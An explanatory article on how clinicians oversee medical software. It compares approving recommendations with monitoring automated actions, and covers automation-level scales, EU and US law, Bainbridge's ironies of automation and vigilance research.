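# Clinicians "on the loop": monitoring versus approving machine recommendations

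## What in, on and out of the loop mean in medicine

Human oversight of clinical software means keeping a doctor, nurse or pharmacist in control of decisions that a machine proposes or makes. A clinician is "in the loop" when they approve each recommendation before anything happens to the patient. They are "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while they supervise and step in if something looks wrong. They are "out of the loop" when the machine acts and nobody reviews the individual case or can stop the machine. The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where a system measures something, acts on the result, and measures again.

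The distinction mattered less when clinical software mostly gave advice and people did the rest. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) describe systems that can prepare executable orders, communicate with patients and start multistep workflows. The usual worry about supervising such systems on the loop is that people stop watching. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that grew out of an interdisciplinary seminar, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note that oversight often means long periods of passive monitoring, which people do badly. The worry is reasonable, but it doesn't by itself justify requiring approval instead, because approval also depends on a person paying attention.

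### One dose, three arrangements

Heparin slows blood clotting, and hospitals often give it as a continuous infusion. Too little lets a clot grow and too much causes bleeding, so staff test how long the patient's blood takes to clot, typically every six hours or so after a change, and adjust the pump. Many hospitals already use a printed table to determine the adjustment. Suppose software applies the table instead, reading each blood result and calculating a new rate.

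With a clinician in the loop, the software proposes a change, such as a cut from 14 to 12 units per kilogram per hour, and the pump stays at 14 until a nurse or doctor confirms it. The clinician sees every case before the change is made. Kandikatla and Radeljić point out in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) that review before action can delay care in an emergency.

With a clinician on the loop, the software resets the pump to 12 without waiting for approval. The clinician can halt the infusion or restore the old rate, but may see the change as it happens, hours later, or never. With the clinician out of the loop, the software resets the pump and nobody can object to that particular change.

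If the clinician does nothing, an in-the-loop system withholds the recommended change, whereas an on-the-loop system makes it. Neither default is safe in itself, since even blocking a change may leave the patient on the wrong dose.

Suppose a nurse draws the blood sample from a line that heparin has just run through. The sample clots slowly, the patient appears to have had too much of the drug, and the software cuts the rate for someone who needs more. An approving clinician has a chance to stop this before the pump changes, whereas a supervising clinician has a chance only once the infusion is running too low. The difference may be small for a slow infusion, but it is very large for a single large injection, because nobody can take the injection back. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of October 2026, accordingly places human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence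 actions and warns against adding it as a nominal final step.

A clinician who has the chance to catch an error may still miss it. Gaube and colleagues give three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant cue has to be available, the person has to notice it, and the person has to interpret it correctly. A screen that shows the clotting time but not where the nurse drew the blood fails the first condition, whether the clinician is approving recommendations or monitoring them. Requiring approval guarantees that the clinician encounters the case, but not that they have the information they need or think it through. Comparing the arrangements would require each one's catch rate, the share of the machine's errors that the person detects in time to prevent harm.

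The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) draws the same three-way division in a one-page graphic, *AI Supports Better Decisions. Humans remain responsible*, and cautions there that a human "check" is not enough. Psychologists use "out of the loop" differently, to describe a supervisor who still has formal control but has lost track of what the machine is doing. A nurse whose role is designed to be on the loop can be out of the loop in this sense by the end of a long shift.

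### Three forms of on-the-loop supervision

"Supervises and can intervene" covers several quite different jobs.

In live monitoring, a person watches the case as it unfolds and can stop the machine. For example, a nurse sees a pump's rate fall from 14 to 12 and presses a button if that seems wrong. The nurse has to pay attention continuously, even though almost nothing goes wrong.

In intervention by exception, a person looks only at cases that the machine or an alarm has flagged. Kandikatla and Radeljić give the example of clinical trial software that processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes on the ones it cannot handle, such as those with coding discrepancies or doubts about seriousness or cause. The person doesn't have to keep watch, but does have to respond promptly and piece together the situation of a patient they had not been following. This approach also depends entirely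 on the flagging rule. An absurdly long clotting time from the contaminated sample would probably trigger it, while a moderately wrong one would look ordinary and go through unseen. Older sources call this approach "management by exception". Aviation researchers also use that phrase for automation that acts unless the operator objects, and they call approval "management by consent".

In an audit, a person reviews all cases, or a sample, after the machine has acted. For example, a pharmacist might review the previous day's heparin changes each morning. This is more like approving than monitoring, because the pharmacist judges separate cases one at a time. The pharmacist may also know how the patient fared. But the review comes too late to prevent the change, so it is mainly useful for finding faults that would otherwise recur.

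A sampled audit is more likely to include a recurring fault than a one-off error. If reviewers look at a random 10% of cases, a single error has a 10% chance of being reviewed. A fault that affects 20 patients has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of appearing in the sample at least once, assuming independent draws, though the reviewer may not recognise it. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals uses a sample of about this size, after a first phase in which a physician verifies 250 renewals in each drug class, according to the law firm Dinsmore in *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

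Deployed systems can combine these forms. A heparin system might hold unusual dose changes for approval, make routine ones by itself and send a sample of the routine changes to the pharmacist. The clinician would then be in the loop for some patients and on the loop for others.

Psychologists have named several ways supervision fails. The vigilance decrement is people's tendency to detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. Automation complacency is checking a machine too little because it has been reliable. Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Only the vigilance decrement is by definition a failure of monitoring. A clinician who approves recommendations all day can also be complacent or biased.

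### Scales of machine authority

Engineers had finer distinctions than in, on and out of the loop long before the debate over medical AI. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT published a ten-level scale of automation in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. The table paraphrases the version Sheridan published in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. Its right-hand column applies the scale to clinical oversight, where levels 5, 6 and 7 matter most.

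| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts | Manual work |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice |
| **5** | **Acts on its suggestion if the person approves** | **In the loop** |
| **6** | **Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts** | **On the loop, with a warning first** |
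| **7** | **Acts, then always informs the person** | **On the loop, with notice afterwards** |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | On the loop only if someone asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | On the loop for reported cases, out of it for the rest |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no human part | Out of the loop |

At level 6, the heparin software might display the new rate with a ten-minute countdown. The clinician sees the case before anything happens, as at level 5, and an attentive clinician would do equally well at either level. But if the clinician is with another patient, the pump stays at 14 at level 5 and drops to 12 at level 6. Comparing the two levels therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the default, because the clinician receives the information at the same point in both.

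The scale also shows how much authority clinicians can hand over when they intervene only by exception. A machine that chooses which completed actions to report to a person is working at level 9, one step from full autonomy, even if those actions are described as "flagged". A machine that stops and waits for approval on difficult cases is working at level 5 for those cases and at level 9 or 10 for the rest.

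Liu and Liu offer a scale for medicine in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* of November 2026, with five levels:

- A0, informational support
- A1, advisory decision support
- A2, human-confirmed execution
- A3, bounded delegated action
- A4, adaptive autonomous management

A level applies to a specific task and action within a workflow, so one product can have several levels at once. For heparin, a chart of clotting times would be A0 and a suggested infusion rate would be A1. Software that loads the new rate into the pump and waits for a button press would be A2. Software allowed to change the rate within set limits without approval would be A3. A4 would presumably cover a system that manages the treatment over days and adapts its approach.

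The two most important boundaries in this scheme are between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the software begins to prepare actions that a machine can execute, and a person must authorise each one before its release. Liu and Liu require that authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. They call the line between A2 and A3 the delegation boundary. Beyond it, the machine may execute actions without anyone authorising the case at the time, so the clinician is on the loop rather than in it. A system with a veto countdown is beyond this boundary, because silence is not explicit authorisation.

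A dental scale with levels L0 to L5 has a similar threshold, though the numbering differs. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* identifies level 3 as the transition from advisory support to delegated execution, and as the point where regulatory and safety demands start to increase.

Neither the engineers' scale nor the clinical ones measure what the person does. Level A3, for example, covers live monitoring, intervention by exception and audit, which require different kinds of attention. Liu and Liu propose further controls, including a record of each system's permissions and operating conditions, and a safety case that ties its authority to evidence from the site where it runs. They also say that assigning a system to a level does not show that it is reliable, and that a hospital may have good reason to stay at A1 or A2.

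### How sources use the labels

AMIA's definitions are probably what most readers expect, but the literature does not use them consistently. *Metrics Driven Human Oversight Framework for AI Systems* (2026), which proposes setting the amount of oversight by a system's measured performance, uses "human in the loop" for real-time monitoring with timely intervention and "human on the loop" for systems that need only periodic review. Live monitoring, which AMIA places on the loop, is therefore in the loop here. Elsewhere, the paper describes in-the-loop staff as reviewing and validating outputs during operation, which sounds more like approval, and says on-the-loop supervision works through "auditing, alerts, or periodic review".

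Kandikatla and Radeljić use a third label, "human in command", for ultimate human authority over a system. Their example, which AMIA would call "in the loop", is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial.

Confusion also arises when "on the loop" is used to describe approval. *From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026) recommends "human-on-the-loop supervision" for an agent that prepares packages of low-risk work for a clinician to review. If nothing happens until the clinician has reviewed the package, the clinician is approving the work rather than monitoring it. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a roadmap for AI in kidney care, has a section on "human-in-the-loop design" under which some actions run automatically, some need a clinician's confirmation and some go to a higher level of review.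 Gaube and colleagues mostly avoid this confusion by sorting oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. But their real-time layer covers any halt, change or override of a single output before harm occurs, so it can include both approval and live monitoring.

A hospital policy that promises "a human in the loop" may mean that a doctor signs every order, or that someone has a dashboard open. The label is less informative than knowing whether the machine waits for approval and when, if ever, a person sees the case.

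### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* text, as amended to July 2026, requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. Its maker must supply it in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, monitor its operation and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output and stop the system safely. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

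Nothing in that list requires case-by-case approval for ordinary medical software. The Article requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Approval satisfies the general duty if the clinician has the means to judge the output, and live monitoring fits the duty's wording closely. Intervention by exception and audit look permissible where the risk is low enough, though a regulator could well decide that a next-day audit is too weak for a drug like heparin. A system that nobody oversees would not comply.

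Article 14 also names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. Overseers must be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, "in particular" where the system supplies information or recommendations for people to decide on. The Act therefore links the only psychological hazard it names chiefly to people who make decisions, rather than to those who monitor a system. Awareness may be a weak remedy. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on AI providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. But hospitals have their own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act*.

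These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which replaced the August 2026 deadline that Dennstädt and colleagues had assumed. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, which covers medical devices.

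The industry lobbied for a separate path for medical devices but did not get one in the Omnibus, the law firm Taylor Wessing reports in *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may still fall outside the high-risk class. The details could also change before 2028. A new Article 2(13) allows limits on specific requirements, including Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the implementing rules by 2 August 2027. A separate proposal, which the law firm Osborne Clarke describes, would stop the Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices and have the Commission write equivalent requirements into device law.

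In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) determines whether decision-support software is a medical device partly by whether a clinician can check its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a device if it works from medical information rather than images or signals, supports or advises a health professional, and enables that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional need not rely primarily on them. The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in January 2026, but the criteria themselves are set by the statute.

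Heparin software that shows the clotting time, the patient's weight, the dosing rule and the resulting rate could plausibly avoid regulation as a medical device. If it also drives the pump, it is a device, because it does more than advise. On-the-loop systems can still be sold under this heavier regulation, and the FDA has authorised insulin pumps that adjust their own delivery. The law thus favours software that lets clinicians review its advice independently, but nobody has to show that they do so.

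A draft Utah law, summarised in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), classifies AI systems by the provider's role in clinical decisions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted the draft on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action without a licensed provider's affirmative decision. A "directive" system acts first, under a pre-approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the case later. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes on its own, and nobody meaningfully reviews its output. Directive and autonomous systems could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state that includes regular audits.

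The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, with authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample of outputs, checking them afterwards, or merely certifying that the software ran or that someone filled in the form does not qualify. Neither does a veto window, in which the output goes through unless the clinician objects, so Sheridan's level 6 is excluded. Even explicit approval does not count if the workload, the time allowed or the information supplied leaves the clinician unable to judge the case. For example, a doctor who signs every heparin change without time to look at any of them has not meaningfully reviewed them.

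## Why monitoring is said to erode vigilance, and why approving may do so too

The case against on-the-loop supervision is older than medical AI. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the first full statement of it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process plants with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge wrote that designers may automate a plant because they think its operators are unreliable, and then leave those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at the two jobs that remain, which are checking that the automation works and taking over when it doesn't.

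### Bainbridge's argument

The problem begins when a machine improves and its errors become rare. A clinician supervising a poor heparin dosing system might see several wrong doses in a shift, but with a good system might not see one for weeks.

Bainbridge, citing Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concluded that watching for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. Manual control only partly solves this, because people who run a process by hand notice odd behaviour in the readings they are using but may be just as poor at noticing changes in the others.

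Operators also come to trust a reliable system. Bainbridge wrote that they will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. This is automation complacency, and it differs from the vigilance decrement, which develops during a watch. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) merges the two by using "vigilance decrement" for clinicians growing less vigilant because AI rarely errs. The difference matters because a break might restore a tired supervisor's attention but would do little for a rested one who sees no reason to check.

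The supervisor also loses track of the situation. Someone controlling a process by hand keeps in mind their predictions and earlier decisions as well as the latest readings, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A nurse who has adjusted a heparin drip all night knows things that a nurse responding to an alarm does not, such as that the rate has been climbing since midnight and that the last blood sample was hard to draw.

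Operators' skills also fade when they only monitor. After months of watching, an experienced operator who used to change a setting with a few smooth actions may overshoot and correct as a novice does, and be unable to tell whether an odd response means a fault in the plant or a clumsy adjustment. Knowledge fades with disuse too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the supervisors of the day were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which the next generation would not have. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry in *Flight rules for clinical AI* about trainee doctors, who might never learn to do what AI does for them. Early evidence from colonoscopy suggests that practising doctors can also lose skills they already have.

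Finally, the supervisor takes over because something has gone wrong, and so needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but is likely to have neither. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, a ventilator that automatically adds oxygen as a patient's lungs fail would keep the blood oxygen reading normal until it had no more oxygen to add.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and its parts can fail separately, since a supervisor may be alert and still have lost the skill to intervene. It also applies unevenly to the three forms of on-the-loop supervision. It counts heavily against live monitoring but less heavily against intervention by exception, which is Bainbridge's own remedy, with an alarm that calls the person when needed. Bainbridge saw a weakness in this remedy too, and asked who notices when the alarm system is not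 working properly.

### Why approval may have the same problem

A clinician who approves hundreds of mostly correct recommendations is also searching for rare errors. If the software is wrong once in 100 cases, that rate is the same whether the clinician sees each case before or after the machine acts, and a clinician who approves has the same reasons to trust the software as one who monitors. On this view, approval spreads attention as thinly as possible, and supervision by exception may protect it better by sending people a small number of cases that are more likely to be wrong.

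Several of Bainbridge's observations support this reversal. Plant managers traditionally forced operators to pay attention by making them keep a log. "Unfortunately people can write down numbers without noticing what they are," Bainbridge remarked. Clinicians can likewise sign a machine's recommendation without taking it in. Ong and colleagues are more hopeful about such routines. They describe pilots who must record altitude and fuel at regular intervals and compare them with a flight plan calculated beforehand. It is probably the comparison that helps, since pilots can't make it without looking at the numbers, and an "approve" button doesn't require one.

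Bainbridge also wrote that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in being "intelligent", so approving may not preserve skill much better than monitoring does. If a hospital installs software because it weighs more factors than a doctor can, a doctor who monitors or approves its recommendations cannot verify its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

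Approval still has some advantages over monitoring. The machine waits for approval before acting, so the clinician rarely has to protect a patient from a change already under way. The clinician must also respond to every case and can, in principle, take longer over a difficult one. The vigilance decrement may therefore be less of a problem for approvers than complacency and automation bias are. In a busy clinic, though, clinicians may not have time to slow down.

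Disagreeing with the machine also takes more work than agreeing. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy, and risking liability if the tool was right. Although a recommendation formally has no effect until a clinician approves it, agreeing becomes the default in practice when there is a queue to clear.

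Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, although the EU's AI Act doesn't require this for ordinary medical software. They call the assumption behind the recommendation "fragile", because clinicians would have to care for patients and reliably correct complex software at the same time. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter had already warned against relying on clinicians' vigilance in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024), and suggested designing systems to support it.

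In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, the legal scholar Nicholson Price (2025) argues that clinicians may be ineffective overseers and may not be available at all. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price attributed the ineffectiveness to lack of time, automation bias and gaps in training. Better attention would not solve the problem of availability. If a tool can do an ophthalmologist's job but needs an ophthalmologist to double-check each answer, it brings no care to a place without one. Price's examples, such as a dermatologist confirming that a lesion is precancerous, are cases of approval, so the criticism applies to the arrangement that people often propose as the safe alternative to monitoring.

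None of this shows that the alternative works. Supervision by exception or audit needs someone to run it, and hospitals often assign no one to do so. Kellie Owens, Zachary Griffen and Lasya Damaraju interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025) and found that monitoring of AI tools was mostly ad hoc. One interviewee recalled a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. A sample of 21, recruited partly through personal contacts, can't establish how common such failures are, but this was a failure of on-the-loop oversight that had nothing to do with fatigue. Price also observes in a later article, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed.

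### What critics and defenders of approval propose

Critics of approval disagree about what should replace it. Price would give clinicians who remain in the loop clear, limited tasks, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to test AI systems on the assumption that no expert is checking them, and experts to audit random samples once the systems are in use. Staff at Grow Therapy, a US mental-health service, already review both flagged and randomly chosen chats with its AI coach, according to *Responsible AI in mental health* (Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, 2026).

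In a *Lancet* viewpoint of June 2026, excerpted by the health-information network HIFA in *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human-in-the-loop oversight works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as protection. They attribute this partly to lack of time, but they also argue that AI can amplify inequities on a large scale, and that a single reviewer is badly placed to see harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups. A doctor might judge every case carefully and never see that the software undertreats one group. Audit could in principle reveal such a pattern across patients, but Abulibdeh and colleagues do not present moving clinicians from approval to monitoring as the answer. In countries where doctors have very large patient loads, they say, any model that assumes continuous human availability is unrealistic and may even add risk.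 They want communities to have the authority to suspend harmful systems, and liability to shift from clinicians to the organisations that build and deploy them.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises four conditions for effective oversight set out by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. The clinician needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene. Approval normally secures the ability to intervene, because nothing has happened yet, but a large volume of cases reduces the time available for each. Supervision by exception frees up time, but the clinician may be unable to intervene because the action has already been taken. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, a paper on military AI, similarly argues that volume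 and tempo reduce the time for review and that irreversibility removes the capacity to intervene.

The American Medical Association (AMA) is the best-known defender of keeping doctors in charge, but its August 2026 framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, has no rule that a doctor must approve every output. The framework lists five lasting responsibilities, including clinical judgment and stewardship of technology. It gives physicians a role in defining where human oversight "remains essential", which implies that it may not be essential everywhere. John Whyte, the association's chief executive, told Caitlin Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, that physicians "have to be in the loop", but he was objecting to the replacement of doctors, and his example was a language model treating a patient with chest pain in an emergency room.

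Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman defend the doctor's role on grounds that don't depend on catching errors, so evidence that doctors are poor at spotting software errors would not refute their position. In an October 2026 commentary, which the University of Virginia describes in *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, they argue that choosing a treatment often has no single correct answer, and that someone has to be accountable for the choice. Deciding whether to give a blood thinner at all to a frail patient who keeps falling is closer to what they have in mind than adjusting heparin according to a table, which mostly does have a correct answer. Parsons and Rodman also say that clinicians own a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the result. A doctor who clicks through 1,000 approvals a day would not meet that standard, so their argument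 seems to favour approving a few important decisions properly over approving everything.

At the other extreme, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla would often remove the human. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), they argue that once AI consistently outperforms people at a task, a human "in (or on) the loop" is likely to make its performance worse. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla runs the care company Curai Health (Daily Briefing, *AI and physicians*, 2026), so both have a financial interest in the conclusion. Still, the harm they describe can happen, because a reviewer who can correct the machine's errors can also overrule it when it is right.

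### An illustrative comparison

Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations a day and 10 are wrong. These numbers and those below are invented for illustration. An alert approver who catches 60% of the errors lets 4 through, while a tired one who catches 30% lets 7 through.

Now suppose a flagging system selects 50 cases, which include 7 of the 10 errors, and a reviewer catches 90% of those 7. On average the reviewer stops 6.3 errors and misses 0.7. The other 3 never reach the reviewer, so 3.7 get through in all.

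Approving 1,000 cases at 30 seconds each takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. Reviewing 50 cases at 3 minutes each takes 2 hours and 30 minutes. An approver who had only 2 hours and 30 minutes for all 1,000 cases would have 9 seconds for each.

| Arrangement | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver catches 60% | 6 | 4 | 8 h 20 min |
| Approver catches 30% | 3 | 7 | 8 h 20 min |
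| Flags include 7 errors; reviewer catches 90% | 6.3 | 3.7 | 2 h 30 min |
| Flags include 5 errors; reviewer catches 90% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2 h 30 min |
| Flags include 7 errors; reviewer catches 90%, but a fifth of those catches come too late | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2 h 30 min |

Let *a* be the approver's catch rate. For supervision by exception, let *f* be the share of errors that the system flags, *r* the share of flagged errors that the reviewer recognises, and *t* the share of those that the reviewer can act on before the harm is irreversible. Supervision by exception stops more errors when

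*f* × *r* × *t* > *a*

If every intervention is in time, the original numbers give 0.7 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.63 on the left side, compared with 0.60 for the alert approver and 0.30 for the tired one. The advantage over an alert approver is only 0.3 errors a day, but the advantage over a tired one is large. The number of errors a day cancels out of the comparison, though it may still affect how well people pay attention.

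Most of the dispute is about *a* and *r*. The example assumes that people do much better on flagged cases, which is plausible because 1 in 7 flagged cases is wrong, compared with 1 in 100 overall, and the reviewer spends six times as long on each flagged case. But a reviewer who caught only 60% of the flagged errors would let 5.8 errors through, more than the alert approver would. Six in 7 flags are false alarms, so people can learn to dismiss flags too.

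If the flagging rule selects only half the errors, even a perfect reviewer cannot stop more than half, and the alert approver does better. The 5 hours and 50 minutes saved each day could be spent checking randomly chosen unflagged cases, about 116 a day at 3 minutes each. This sample would contain an error only about every third day, so it would prevent little harm directly. Over 20 working days, however, it would contain about seven errors that the flags had missed, enough to reveal that the rule has a gap. This partly answers Bainbridge's question about who watches the alarm.

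Wrongly overruling the machine could change the result. If the approver who catches 6 errors also overturns 1% of the 990 correct recommendations, that adds about 10 new errors, leaving more wrong decisions than if nobody had checked. The break-even rate is about 0.6%. The reviewer of flagged cases sees only 43 correct recommendations and could overturn almost 15% of them before adding more errors than they caught. Counting errors equally is crude, since an unnecessary delay may matter much less than an overdose.

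Approval's clearest advantage is that every correction comes before the machine acts, although correct treatments may wait for hours in the same queue. A reviewer who steps in afterwards has a narrow lead over the alert approver, but loses it if more than about 5% of the catches come too late. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, accordingly argues that safeguards should depend on reversibility and urgency, among other things. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds, and that nobody should build the plant if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. For a single large injection of heparin, *t* is close to zero unless the software holds the dose until someone has reviewed it, which puts the clinician back in the loop for that patient.

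## Laboratory experiments on watching automation

Bainbridge's argument combines failures that psychologists study separately. A person may miss a rare signal, check a reliable machine too seldom, or know that the machine has failed and still take over slowly. Laboratory experiments are useful because the experimenter plants every fault and so knows how many the participants missed, which a hospital usually doesn't know.

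### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searching for German submarines on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips on their screens as a watch went on. The US National Research Council chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that they had extensive training and every reason to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

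Mackworth replaced the radar with a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and participants had to report the skip. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about 1% of the pointer's movements.

Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. A half-hour break after the first 30 minutes fully restored it. Shalev writes that participants who also had to wait for a telephone call did worse overall, but improved sharply when the call came an hour in, with a message encouraging them to try harder. Others watched a second display and knew to expect more signals when an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone on it, but this made no difference.

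The call may have helped mainly by breaking the monotony. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) group the call with rest breaks as an interruption, and report that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Mackworth's participants were military personnel. Noyes notes that shorter watches, feedback and, in the short term, amphetamines also improved their detection.

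The clock test involves no machine decisions for participants to trust or distrust. It is therefore evidence for the vigilance decrement in people with little else to do, but not for automation complacency.

### Why detections fall

People may report fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from everything else, because they have become more reluctant to report anything doubtful, or because they have stopped looking for a while. Signal detection theory separates the first two explanations by counting false alarms as well as correct detections, or "hits". It measures sensitivity as

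*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

Suppose a nurse watching a monitor reports 90% of real problems and 4.5% of harmless readings, which makes *d′* about 3.0. Two hours later, the nurse reports only 76% of real problems. If false alarms have fallen to 1.1%, *d′* is still 3.0, and the nurse has become more cautious about reporting. If false alarms have stayed at 4.5%, *d′* has dropped to 2.4, and the nurse has become worse at telling real problems from harmless readings. A hospital might fix caution by making it easier to raise a doubtful case, but that can't fix poor discrimination.

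Opinion on which explanation is right has shifted back and forth. In the 1970s John Swets, who helped develop the theory, found that in nearly every experiment a stricter standard for reporting explained at least part of the decline, and often all of it. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that a loss of sensitivity was also common.

David Thomson and colleagues disputed this in 2016. They argued that people raise almost no false alarms in many modern tasks, so the false-alarm rate can hardly fall, and growing caution looks like a loss of sensitivity. In an experiment that produced more false alarms, the apparent loss disappeared. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues challenged the paper's method and theory in 2017. In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani applied a newer technique and found evidence of growing caution, loss of sensitivity and lapses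 of attention together. When other researchers used the technique on a large existing dataset, they found evidence of lapses of attention instead of a loss of sensitivity.

Klein and Feltmate conclude that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but that rejecting all of them is unwarranted. In another 2025 review, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues say researchers still do not firmly understand what determines the size and timing of the decline. The finding that people detect less over time on such tasks is among the best established in psychology, but it is still unclear why this happens and how much less a given person will detect.

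### When targets are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It differs from the vigilance decrement in that it doesn't depend on how long someone has been watching.

In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun showed participants a row of six disks every two seconds. The target was a row in which one disk was slightly larger than the others. For some participants 2% of rows contained a target, and for others as many as 36% did. When targets were rarer, people made fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, apparently because they had come to expect no target and wanted more evidence before reporting one.

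As clinical software improves, its remaining errors therefore become harder to catch. The improved software may still be worth having. In an invented example, software makes 10 errors a day and a clinician catches 60% of them, so 4 get through. If better software makes 2 errors a day and the clinician catches only 30%, an average of 1.4 get through. Patients are better off, even though the clinician's detection rate looks worse.

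The effect should apply to approving at least as much as to monitoring, because judging one row of disks after another is much like working through a queue of recommendations.

### Checking a reliable machine too little

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had forty participants work on a simplified flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The automation missed some faults, which the participants were supposed to catch.

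For some participants, the automation corrected faults at a constant rate, either about 87% or about 56%. For others, it switched between the two rates every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were catching roughly a third of the faults it missed, compared with roughly four-fifths for those whose automation kept changing. In a second experiment, participants had no steering or fuel to manage. They detected faults very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference to their detection.

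Parasuraman and colleagues presented this as the first experimental evidence of how automation complacency affects performance. Strikingly, people missed more faults when the machine was predictable, even if it wasn't especially good. But this happened only when they had other tasks, which makes it harder to interpret as complacency. The experiment measured how many faults people detected, not how often they looked at the gauges. Someone with three tasks who looks less often at the one that is mostly automated may be dividing their attention sensibly, and will still miss faults. To call that complacent, one would have to show that they checked less often than the machine's record justified.

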